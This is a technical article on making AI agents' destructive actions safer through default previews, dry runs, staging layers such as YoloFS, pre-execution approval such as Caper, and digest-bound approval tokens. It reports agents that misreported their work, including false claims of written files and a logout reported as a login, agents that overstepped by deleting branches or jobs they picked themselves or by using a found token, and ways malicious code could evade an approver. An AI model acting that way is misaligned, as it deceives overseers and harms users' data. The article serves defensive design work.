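An agent can get an option's name wrong as well as its value. Google's field is `dryRun` and Pixir's is `dry_run`, so an agent that uses both could easily mix them up. According to its documentation, discord-mcp's validation library removes arguments it doesn't recognise. If a tool is live by default, such a library could discard a misspelt request for a preview, and the tool would delete the accounts. When the handler previews by default, a discarded `live` only results in a preview. Rejecting unknown arguments is better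 still, because the caller learns of the mistake. Arcjet does this and has also turned off "did you mean" suggestions, because an agent may take a suggestion as a sign that its command almost worked.

A positive name such as `live` also helps people investigate an accident, because they can search the logs for `live=True` to find every call that asked for a live run. With an optional `--dry-run` flag, they would have to search for calls that lack the flag.

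This approach requires someone to write a preview for every tool with side effects. Pixir's design record lists this as an obligation and leaves reviewers to enforce it. The CLI Agent Spec instead requires the framework (the shared code that runs a program's commands) to refuse to register any command that declares a safe default but has no dry-run path. A programmer then discovers the missing preview before an agent can call the command.

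### When a preview passes for finished work

Previewing by default creates a new way to fail. Suppose the company schedules the clean-up for every Sunday night and forgets `--live`. The command previews the deletion, deletes nothing and exits with status zero. The scheduler marks each run as successful, and the company keeps data it may have promised customers it would erase.

A similar failure happened at ConnectOnion, which makes a framework for building agents. *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work* (August 2026) describes four agent jobs that ran in sequence overnight. The first job reached its step limit and printed "Task incomplete", but it exited with code zero, so the scheduler launched the other three as if it had finished. The cause was a step limit, not a dry run, but the scheduler would make the same mistake with a preview because it read the exit code and ignored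 the text.

Agents can make this mistake too. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that its agent claimed to have written several files and passed the tests, although none of the new files existed on disk. The agent later said it had mistaken a shadow copy of the filesystem for the real one. This is one user's unconfirmed complaint, and the explanation is the agent's own, but anyone who builds previews or staging should expect this confusion.

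The response format is the main defence. In the account-deletion handler, the preview and the live result have different values in two fields. `effect` is `would_delete` in one and `deleted` in the other, and `dry_run` appears in both. If the field appeared only in previews, a caller could take its absence to mean that the deletion was real, when an older version of the tool might simply not have the field. A scheduled job can check both values before it reports success:

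```python
result = delete_inactive_accounts(live=True)
if result["dry_run"] is not False or result["effect"] != "deleted":
    raise RuntimeError("No confirmed deletion")
```

This check would catch a forgotten `live=True`. It relies on the handler's own report, so a careful job would also confirm in the database that the listed accounts are gone. It should not rely on the agent's summary. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what happened*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an agent that was supposed to log in to a website but clicked the logout link by mistake, then reported the login link on the page as evidence of a successful login.

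Community proposals disagree about which exit code a dry run should return. The CLI Agent Spec requires a default preview to return zero and set the `ok` field to true, so a script that reads only those two values can't tell a preview from a deletion. *Dry-run & Idempotency*, another proposal for command-line tools, gives dry runs their own exit code, 9. Similarly, ConnectOnion now returns a nonzero exit code when an agent runs out of steps before finishing a job, with an `outcome` field that gives the reason.

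A separate exit code seems better for any command that a scheduler might run, because many schedulers check nothing else. But an agent may read any nonzero code as a failure and try to fix it by adding `--live`. The CLI Agent Spec raises the same objection to the confirmation error. A handler that the harness calls directly returns fields and has no exit code, so the programmer can return an ordinary result to the agent and add exit code 9 only to the command-line version that the scheduler runs.

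### A safe default is not a consent gate

The handler now has a safe default but no consent gate, because the model can set the `live` argument itself, just as it could turn off a `dry_run` setting.

The CLI Agent Spec blurs this distinction. Its sample code for agents requests a preview, checks the scope and then runs the command again with `--live`, without involving a person. Yet the spec requires every live run's response to include `confirmed: true`. Someone reading the log after an accident might conclude that a person had agreed to the deletion, but the field shows only that the caller added `--live`.

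The safeguard in discord-mcp requires an operator to start the server with `MCP_DRY_RUN=false` and the agent to add `__confirm: true` to each destructive call. While the operator's setting stays on its default, no agent can make a live run through the roughly 70 tools it covers. But once the operator changes the setting, the only remaining confirmation comes from the agent itself. The operator has in effect given standing permission for all those tools, including the ones that ban members and delete channels. The server can also prompt the user during a call, but only some client programs can display the prompt.

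Arcjet's confirmation also relies on trust. The agent is supposed to show the user the list of changes and wait, but it already has the full command and could run it immediately. Arcjet acknowledges that this step doesn't replace server-side authorization. Agent-First CLI's *Signal Danger* warns that even an approval token, a one-time code that comes with the preview, proves little if the agent can copy it into the next call.

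For account deletion, the simplest remedy is to give the model a tool that has no `live` argument:

```python
# The only version the model can call
def preview_inactive_accounts(inactive_days=730):
    return delete_inactive_accounts(inactive_days)
```

The harness doesn't give the agent access to `delete_inactive_accounts`, and calls it with `live=True` only after someone with authority over the accounts has agreed. The agent must have no other way to reach the database. If it can run shell commands and read the database password from a file, it can delete the accounts without using either function, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.

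### Written rules and enforced controls

Many developers rely on written instructions instead. *Rewrite your CLI for AI agents*, by Justin Poehnelt, describes a command-line tool for Google Workspace that comes with more than 100 instruction files for agents. These files can include rules such as "Always use --dry-run for mutating operations". The flag is still optional, however. The reminder probably lowers the rate at which agents omit it, but the omission arithmetic still applies to the remaining rate.

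The server for MainWP, a dashboard for managing many WordPress websites, instructs the AI to present a plan and get the user's approval before changing a site. MainWP acknowledges that these instructions enforce nothing, because how they are handled depends on each client program. By default, the server also rejects deletions, and any other operation not marked as non-destructive, unless they arrive with a valid confirmation from an earlier step. This account comes from MainWP itself, which warns that a flawed client could still treat "hmm, maybe" as a yes.

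A developer could try to turn each written rule into an enforced one. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code's built-in controls would allow this. Developers write instructions for Claude Code in a CLAUDE.md file. The program separately offers controls such as permission rules, which block a matching command or ask the user about it. Yan collected 481 CLAUDE.md files from public GitHub repositories and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged that 144 of those rules (16.6%) had a matching control.

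That figure is probably too high. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages and settled their disagreements. Under their strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and whose approval it required, and 4.4% of the security rules passed (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under a looser standard, which only required the control to be able to target the right command, file or website, 14.3% passed.

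The examples show why so few rules pass. "Do not run rails credentials" can be enforced because a permission rule can block that exact command. For "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", a permission rule can recognise the command but can't detect whether a release is under way, so it would have to apply every time or never. "Never commit secrets" fails because the built-in controls don't inspect the contents of a commit. A rule's wording gives little indication of whether a control could enforce it. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because developers put rules in and get no feedback from Claude Code on whether anything will enforce them.

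The study covers one product and a sample that leans towards new, little-known projects. Its search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a set of files that one practitioner read in full. The study doesn't show that the other 95.6% of rules went unenforced, since a team may enforce them with its own code. It also doesn't show that written rules are useless, and Yan cites a finding that removing a single sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

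Handlers can enforce some of the rules that permission patterns can't, because they have access to more information. Take the rule that the agent must never delete a customer with an unpaid invoice. A permission rule sees only the name of the tool and its arguments, which don't mention invoices. The function that selects the accounts can look them up:

```python
def find_inactive(inactive_days):
    return [a for a in all_accounts()
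            if days_since_login(a) > inactive_days
            and not has_unpaid_invoice(a)]
```

The preview and the live run both call this function, so both leave out customers who owe money, even if the agent's instructions don't include that rule.

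## Making the preview match what will happen

The account-deletion handler can preview its work accurately because the same code selects the accounts in both modes. Shell commands are harder to preview. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make` when a user asks it to remove the files left over from an earlier build and compile the project again. What `clean` does depends on the project's Makefile, which lists the commands for each step. In one project it deletes only the `build` folder, but in another it deletes `src` and `.git`, which hold the source code and its history. An approver (the person or program that allows or blocks an action) who reads only the command can't tell which folders it will delete.

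The old preview option, `make -n`, would show the deletion command if it were in the Makefile itself. If the Makefile called a script that ran the command, `make -n` would print only the call to the script.

There are several other ways to produce a preview, and they differ mainly in how much of the action they observe.

| Method | What happens during the preview | What it could reveal about `make clean` in the second project |
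|---|---|---|
| Permission check | A service checks whether the caller may make the request | The agent has permission to run it |
| Validation without saving | The service processes the request but doesn't store the result | The request is well formed |
| Prediction | A model reads the command, and perhaps the files behind it | It probably deletes `src` and `.git` |
| Pre-execution | The command runs in an isolated copy | It deleted `src` and `.git` in the copy |
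| Staging | The command runs, and a separate layer holds its changes | `src` and `.git` are missing from the staged version |

### Checks that stop before the action

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a request to the server-rental service EC2 can include a `DryRun` setting, which makes EC2 check whether the caller has permission without carrying out the request. EC2 returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not, so an agent that treats every error as a failure could mistake permission for a refusal. A dry run on the key-management service KMS also checks the request's parameters. AWS bills each KMS dry run as a standard request and counts it against the customer's request limit, so previewing every call doubles the number of requests. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) reports that the data-streaming service Kinesis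 gained a dry-run option on 1 September 2026.

A permission check can keep an agent from starting a job it can't finish, but it gives an approver almost nothing to judge. At PocketOS the token had permission to delete the volume, so a check like EC2's would have passed.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, offers a fuller dry run. Users send its central server a description of what they want to run, often with the command-line tool `kubectl`. With the option `--dry-run=server`, the server handles the request almost as usual. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in default values, validates the result and passes it through the admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the final object without storing it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends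 this option for previewing the defaults that the server will add.

Like a warning email sent from inside `find_inactive`, the admission controllers could have side effects during a dry run. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design proposal for the feature, gives the example of the quota controller, which changes the remaining allowance as requests arrive. Without modification, it would have let dry runs use up the allowance. The developers had to check every built-in controller and change those with side effects. The server also refuses to process a dry run unless every controller involved is declared to have no side effects in that mode. Kubernetes has to trust the plug-in author's declaration, much as an MCP client has to trust a tool's hints, but if the author declares nothing, the server refuses the preview rather than risk an accidental change.

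A Kubernetes dry run shows the object that the server would store. In a real run, other programs then start and stop software to match that object. The dry run can't show whether the new software will start properly or whether stopping the old version will cut off customers.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested turning dry runs like those of AWS and Kubernetes into previews that a user approves before a change becomes final. The Kubernetes dry run could work as a preview of a configuration change because it returns something a person can inspect. The AWS dry run would need to return the change's effects as well as whether the change is permitted.

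### Predicting the effects with a model

When a service offers no dry run, a language model can guess what a call would do. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, used a model to imitate tools by writing a plausible result for each call an agent made. The aim was to find agents' risky actions without building and endangering a real system for every test. Guessed results are sensible for this purpose because a tester mainly wants to know what the agent would try.

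Wu and colleagues point out that an emulated effect is only the model's prediction of what the call will do. If the Makefile calls a compiled program whose source code is missing, the model has little to base its preview on.

Later tests of agents moved to real execution. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) contains 716 tasks in which agents run commands inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. Each task provides a small software project and a reasonable request. In some tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in a project file or a tool's output. In others there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous method, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, the project contains a warning that the request is unsafe, such as a sign that the database is in production. SABER records the commands and the resulting changes,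 and judges the whole run for harm. Of the 13 models tested, even the best caused harm in more than 54% of tasks.

### Caper runs the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that uses pre-execution. It runs every shell command in an isolated copy and then decides whether to keep the result. The agent works inside a Docker container.

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container.
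2. It runs the command there, with networking off and a time limit. A Linux tool called strace records the processes that the command starts, the files it reads and changes, the connections it attempts and the text it prints. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. A program condenses this record into a short effects report.
4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block", with a confidence score and a brief reason.
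5. If the answer is "allow", the harness keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it is "block", the harness discards the container, starts a fresh one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In the second `make clean` project, the command would delete `src` and `.git` in the container, the report would list both deletions, and a block would restore the folders. In the first project, the report would list only the `build` folder, and the harness could commit the result.

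An allowed command runs only once. The harness keeps the state that the approver examined, so nothing can change between the preview and the commit. A handler that previews in one call and deletes in another doesn't prevent changes between the two calls.

The report has to be short because strace records far too much. In Wu and colleagues' SABER tests, the median raw record was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, printed output and reads of secrets. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. When a command prints something or tries to send it, the report also lists the files the same process had already read. For any secret it recognises, it includes the type but never the value. If it leaves events out, it states how many, so the approver knows the report is incomplete.

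One of the recorded commands was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like it checks the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, then printed some text and tried to connect to outside addresses. A list of file changes would have shown none of this, because the script changed no files. The approver blocked the command because a dependency check needs neither passwords nor those connections.

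Blocking a command can also lead the agent to a better method. In another task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. The report couldn't show the tables because the database was a binary file, but it showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver inferred data loss and blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. The inference was correct, though a legitimate clean-up would also shrink the file.

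### How well Caper works

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on SABER's 682 shell-only tasks. Five are approvers that judge an action from text, such as the command or the conversation. The sixth, Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS, stages changes. All the tests used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

They also built YoloFS-Ext, a benchmark that extends a set of tests from the YoloFS project. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, a harmless-sounding request asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The damage may come from a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool is harmless. If the approver blocks the tool in a twin, that counts as a false block.

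| System | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| Five approvers that read text | 14.8–18.8% | 44.0–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's harm rate was 6.7% on SABER, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other six, and 7.8% on YoloFS-Ext, compared with 35.3% to 94.1%. Wu and colleagues also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, keeping the same agent and approver model. On SABER, the harm rate was 14.8% with the classifier and 10.0% with Caper. The gap was much wider on YoloFS-Ext, where the classifier let harm through in 62.7% of tasks and Caper in 6.9%.

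The 94.1% is the result for TS-Guard, a model that scores proposed calls, and it is worse than the result with no approver. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of commands on YoloFS-Ext but stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks. It may have blocked commands the agent would have used to inspect the tool first.

The developers tested their own system, and they designed YoloFS-Ext around the kind of hidden harm that Caper can detect and a text-based approver can't. SABER is the fairer comparison because another team wrote it. Wu and colleagues changed its scoring rules after finding that the original rules counted some harmless commands as harmful, but Caper still had the lowest rate under the original rules, 9.0% against 16.0% for the next-best existing system. Each system ran each task once. The 95% confidence interval for Caper's SABER result is 5.0% to 9.1%, well below the next-best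 system's 12.2% to 18.0%.

Caper's lead on SABER comes mostly from preventing harms that are hard to see in a command. Information leaks fell from 27.2% of the relevant tasks without approval to 4.3% with Caper, and code tampering fell from 16.7% to 2.6%. Caper did worse than CARE, a checker that relies largely on fixed rules, at preventing filesystem harm, which occurred in 10.6% of the relevant tasks with Caper and 8.5% with CARE. A report of a command's effects adds less when the command is obviously a deletion, and someone still has to decide whether the user wanted it.

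The 1.0% block rate for twins counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so it must have interrupted at least five twins at some point. On SABER, it blocked 23.7% of all commands, and the share of tasks that the agent safely completed fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. SABER has no harmless twins, so these figures don't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

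### Predicted and observed effects compared

Wu and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit comes from running the command. They gave the same approver the full conversation and varied what else it received.

| Extra evidence | YoloFS-Ext: harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

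A model made its prediction by reading the command and the files behind it, up to 16 files and three levels deep. Prediction reduced harm about as much as observation did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, because a prediction left it unsure. It blocked every twin that used a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, and 46.2% of those that used a plain script, which the model could read. Observation removed nearly all of these false blocks. Prediction might be good enough for an action that people rarely need, but users would soon switch off an approver that blocked most harmless builds and tests.

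Extra context wasn't always useful. When the approver saw only the command and the observed effects, without the request or the conversation, harm dropped to 1.0% and the approver blocked no twins. Perhaps the conversation had given it reasons to excuse the damage. This result doesn't show that an approver can do without the user's request, because the damaged file in YoloFS-Ext is never mentioned in the request. In ordinary work, the user may well have asked for the deletion.

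A report also doesn't make up for a weak approver. When a less capable model was the approver, showing it the observed effects cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The changed lines in the report matter too. Without them, harm was 13.7%, because an overwritten file appeared only as a file whose size had changed.

Running the command in a sandbox first adds little time or expense. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the effects report, and the sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, so the total wait is probably between half a minute and a minute. Model fees were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the report and $0.006 with no approver, so most of the increase comes from having a model judge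 every command.

### YoloFS holds changes until the user commits them

Caper decides after every command, whereas YoloFS lets the agent carry on and leaves the decision to the user at the end. YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk and keeps a map of where each file's contents are stored. If the agent deletes `src/app.js`, YoloFS marks the path as empty in the map. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and points the map to the copy. The agent and its later commands read the changed version, while the original files on the disk stay as they were.

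YoloFS also records each change in a journal. After every command, it adds a marker that serves as a snapshot, and it shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier marker and try something else. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can undo a rollback and the user can see what the agent tried.

When the agent has finished, the user reviews the remaining differences and commits them, discards them or leaves them for later. The filesystem recognises requests from the agent's side and rejects any that try to commit changes or alter the access rules. Staging can't undo a read, so secrets need a different treatment. If a path has no settled rule, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user, naming the file and the process. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.

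None of this slows the computer much. Zhong and colleagues measured read and write speeds within about 2% of those of an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a realistic session working on the Linux kernel, the only extra delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

The YoloFS tests used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten of the 11 projects. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In one of those eight, it saw that a formatting command had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents, so it read the command's script and concluded that the script was destructive. In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original,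 which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. YoloFS still held back the changes in all three projects, so a user could have rejected them.

Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting one file, to count how often each harness needed the user.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Interactions per task | Inside the project | Outside it | Through a link to an outside file or folder |
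|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

YoloFS needed less than half as many interactions as plain Claude Code. The reduction came mostly from work inside the project, where staging made prompts unnecessary. Codex needed just as few interactions because it prompts the user only when a command has to leave its sandbox. The count excludes the final review, in which a YoloFS user has to read the changes. That omission is large for one-step tasks but matters less in a long session, where a single review can replace dozens of prompts.

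### Two verdicts on YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS prevented harm to the real files in all 11 of their damage tasks, while Wu and colleagues report harm in 35.3% of their 102 tasks. The agents in the two tests behaved more alike than these figures suggest. In Zhong's test the agent repaired the damage in 73% of tasks, and in Wu's about 65% of runs ended without harm. The gap between 73% and 65% could easily be chance, since Zhong's test had only 11 tasks, and the two tests also used different models.

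Most of the disagreement is about scoring. Zhong's team counts damage as prevented if it is still in the staging layer, since the user can reject it. Wu's team judges the staged files as the agent hands them over, which in effect assumes the user accepts everything. Neither team had a person do the review. On Wu's figures, a reviewer would have to catch 28 of the 36 harmful results, or 78%, for YoloFS to match Caper.

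Wu and colleagues identify a weakness in leaving the repair to the agent, which was often satisfied with the result of the command it had just run. It went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where it never went back, 33 ended in harm. The agent safely completed the user's request in 22.5% of the dangerous tasks when it handled the repair itself, compared with 60.8% under Caper, which undoes a single command and explains why.

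Wu and colleagues' SABER result for YoloFS, 21.2% harm against 19.7% with no approval, is weaker evidence. The two confidence intervals overlap for about three quarters of their width, and the YoloFS runs used Claude Code, while the runs with no approval used SABER's own agent loop. Wu and colleagues explain the result by saying that nobody can take back a secret once an agent has sent it. But their setup reproduced only the part of YoloFS that the agent sees, its change summaries and undo commands, and blocked nothing. The real system would have prompted the user before the agent sent some of those secrets, at least for files outside the project.

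The two designs could work together. A staging layer could hold the changes while an independent approver examined each command's effects, so the user would see fewer bad changes in the final review. Neither team has tested that combination.

### Acting first and undoing later

GoEX executes an action without previewing it, then shows the user the result and lets them undo it. Patil and colleagues justify this by arguing that people judge results more easily than plans.

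To undo an action on a web service, GoEX looks for a matching undo call in a table. For example, the undo call for posting a Slack message deletes the message. If the table has no entry, GoEX uses a language model to write the undo call. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this "gives no guarantees". They say their philosophy is to let the model be wrong at most once, because the table then records whether the undo call worked. Even one mistake may be unacceptable if the call deletes a customer's data. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it lists.

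For databases, GoEX offers a safer option. It can begin a transaction, a group of changes that the database holds back until someone commits them, and leave it open until the user decides. This is a form of staging enforced by the database. It is slower, and other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. The alternative is to make the change at once and have a model write the reverse operation. GoEX can test that operation on a miniature database in a container, but a model also writes the miniature, so the test may miss problems that occur only with the real data.

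GoEX can undo the deletion of an email by saving a copy first, but it can't unsend one. For actions it can't undo, it limits the possible damage by giving the agent only the credentials that the task seems to need. If a user asks for a Slack message, the agent can access their Slack account but not their bank account. The 2024 version chose the credentials by searching the user's request for the name of the service. This keeps the agent away from unrelated accounts, but an agent allowed to send email can still send the wrong message.

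Undo also comes too late for anyone the change has already harmed, such as PocketOS's customers. GoEX suits actions that can be reversed quickly and with certainty before anyone else notices them, and many of those could go through a staging layer instead.

### Effects that leave the machine

Caper can roll back a container because it controls everything inside. It can't undo changes on a remote server, so the container has no network access. If a command tries to connect, the approver learns the destination and which files the command had read, but not what the server would have done.

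If Caper had pre-executed the PocketOS deletion, its report would have shown a process failing to reach Railway. The approver would also have seen the command, which included `volumeDelete` and an identifier, and might well have blocked it. But nothing inside the container showed that the volume held production data or that deleting it would also delete the backups. A full preview had to come from Railway because only Railway had that information.

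Turning the network off also breaks the rule that the observed run is the one that takes effect. If a command is meant to send something, keeping the container's state doesn't send it. Somebody has to run the command again with the network on, and nobody has observed that live run.

Wu and colleagues suggest two ways to soften this. The harness could route traffic to a recording proxy, which logs each request and returns a placeholder, so that the attempted request appears in the report. It could also allow traffic to approved addresses, such as the package registries from which projects download other people's code. They argue that a rollback still works in that case because whatever the command downloads lands in the container. That is true of downloads, but developers also publish packages to registries, and a rollback can't withdraw those. The harness would therefore have to allow reading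 from the registry and block writing to it.

### Steps that need an earlier step's output

Agents often chain calls. Suppose the software company asks its agent to merge two customers by creating a new account and moving 40 invoices into it. A dry run of the first step creates nothing, so the second step has no account number to use. The handler could invent one, but then the preview of the move would refer to an account that doesn't exist, and any check on that account would fail or return made-up data.

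Server-side validation has the same difficulty. If a Kubernetes user previews creating a namespace (a named group for other objects), the server doesn't store it. A second dry run that puts a program in that namespace can then fail because the namespace doesn't exist, even though the two live requests would succeed if run in order.

Staging solves the problem for local files. Under YoloFS, a command that compiles a program writes it to the staging layer, and the next command can run it from there. Caper solves it by committing each allowed command before the agent proposes another, so the agent always works with real output. But the approver sees only one step at a time and may allow a step that looks harmless but only makes sense as part of a bad plan.

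For remote services, the harness can either show a partial preview or carry out a real first step. A database transaction can hold both steps of the merge together, if the provider allows it. Similarly, a purchase could start with a temporary hold, as Trofimov and Novikov want for flight bookings, which would return a real reference number before any money moves. Otherwise, the harness should preview the steps it can, mark the others as unknown, and ask again once the first step has produced its result. Invented values would make the preview look more complete than it is.

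### Behaviour that varies between runs

A preview describes one run at one moment. A script that deletes logs older than 30 days will choose different files tomorrow. Another may test on a random sample of records, which can differ each time. If a tool previews in one run and acts in another, its effects may differ from the ones the approver consented to, even if no one has changed the data in between.

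Caper avoids this for the command it has just run, because it keeps that run's result. But approval of that run shouldn't carry over to the next time the agent runs the same script. Running a program in the isolated copy can also change its behaviour. For example, a program that can't reach the network may use an old download that it wouldn't use with a working connection.

Malicious code could exploit the difference by detecting the sandbox and doing nothing harmful inside it, or by planting something that acts later, such as a script that runs at the next startup. Caper instructs its approver to look for such delayed effects, and the report would show a change to a startup file. An attacker could also split the damage across several commands that each look harmless, or print text to mislead the approver, since the printed output is part of the evidence. Wu and colleagues list most of these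 attacks and note that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. The harm rates they report therefore apply to mistakes and to malicious code written without Caper in mind.

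## Taking consent and tying it to one action

After the user sees a preview, the harness still has to check whether they agree, and then make sure the live run does exactly what they agreed to. This is difficult because agents choose details the user never mentioned, and the data can change while the user is deciding.

### What makes consent explicit

Consent to a live run is explicit when it meets four conditions:

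- The person giving it has authority over everything the run would change.
- They have seen the effects as well as the command.
- Their answer covers a named action and its extent, such as which accounts or how much money.
- They can refuse, and the harness treats silence as a refusal.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two requests that fail this test, both from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Git branches, which are separate lines of work, can exist on the user's own machine or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

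| Condition | "Clean up old branches" | "Cancel my job" |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user may not own every branch on the server | The job may belong to someone else |
| Effects seen | The user saw no list of branches | The user didn't see which job the agent had picked |
| Action and extent named | "Clean up" need not mean delete, and "old" has no date | The user named the action but not the job |
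| Chance to refuse | None before the command | None before the command |

Anthropic's rule for such cases is that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". Taken literally, this would make agents tiresome to use, because people delegate work partly to avoid specifying every detail. A preview makes the rule workable. The agent can still pick the job, but the harness then shows the user a prompt such as "Cancel job 8841, started by Priya 31 hours ago?" Priya can authorize the agent's choice by answering yes, and any other user will see that the agent picked the wrong job.

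Anthropic also treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order, and warns that "one approval isn't a pattern". A user who let the agent delete one branch yesterday has not agreed to another deletion today.

### When 212 accounts become 240

Suppose the account-deletion tool produces a preview on Monday that lists 212 inactive accounts. The manager responsible for them approves it on Wednesday. By then the query matches 240, because 29 more accounts have passed the two-year cutoff and one customer on the list has logged in. If the harness now calls `delete_inactive_accounts(live=True)`, the handler runs the query again and deletes all 240, including 29 the manager never saw.

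Saving Monday's list and deleting exactly those accounts would protect the 29, but it would also delete the account of the customer who has just come back. The live run must therefore match what the manager approved, and the reasons for approving it must still hold.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script.

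Security engineers call the gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". It is an old problem in operating systems but has been little studied in agents. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of the problem in agents. It uses 66 tasks in which something can change after the agent has checked it. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the state and fusing tools reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. A review from July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found one other paper on the problem, about agents that operate web browsers.

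### An approval token for exactly these accounts

A more dependable remedy is an approval token, a record that permits one specific live run. An approval service outside the agent creates it after the manager accepts the list. The token contains a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the operation, its arguments and the account numbers. Changing any of these produces a different digest.

```python
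def digest(operation, arguments, ids):
    text = json.dumps([operation, arguments, sorted(ids)], sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

# Runs in the approval service, after the approver has accepted the list
def issue_token(approver, operation, arguments, ids):
    return approvals.create(
        approver=approver,
        digest=digest(operation, arguments, ids),
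        expires=now() + timedelta(minutes=15),
    )

# Replaces the direct call with live=True
def delete_approved_accounts(token, inactive_days=730):
    with database.transaction(isolation="serializable"):
        ids = [a.id for a in find_inactive(inactive_days)]
        current = digest("delete_accounts",
                         {"inactive_days": inactive_days}, ids)
        if not approvals.use(token, current):
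            raise PermissionError("No valid approval for these accounts")
        for account_id in ids:
            delete_account(account_id)
```

`approvals.use` succeeds only if the token exists, has not expired or been used or revoked, and has a digest that matches the current one. It then marks the token as used. On Wednesday the digest of the 240 accounts doesn't match the digest of the 212, so the handler deletes nothing. The harness can show the manager a new preview that highlights the 29 additions and the one removal.

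The check and the deletion happen in one database transaction. The "serializable" setting makes the database behave as if transactions ran one after another, so a customer can't log in unnoticed between the check and the deletion. The 15 minutes start when the manager approves. If the manager opens the request two days after the preview, the harness should run the preview again before showing it, or the token will be stale from the start.

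In a busy database, the list may change so often that no token ever matches. The handler could then delete only the accounts that are both on the approved list and still inactive (211 here) and leave the 29 for the next preview. That is reasonable for separate deletions if the manager knows about the rule, but it would be wrong for a set of bank transfers that have to balance.

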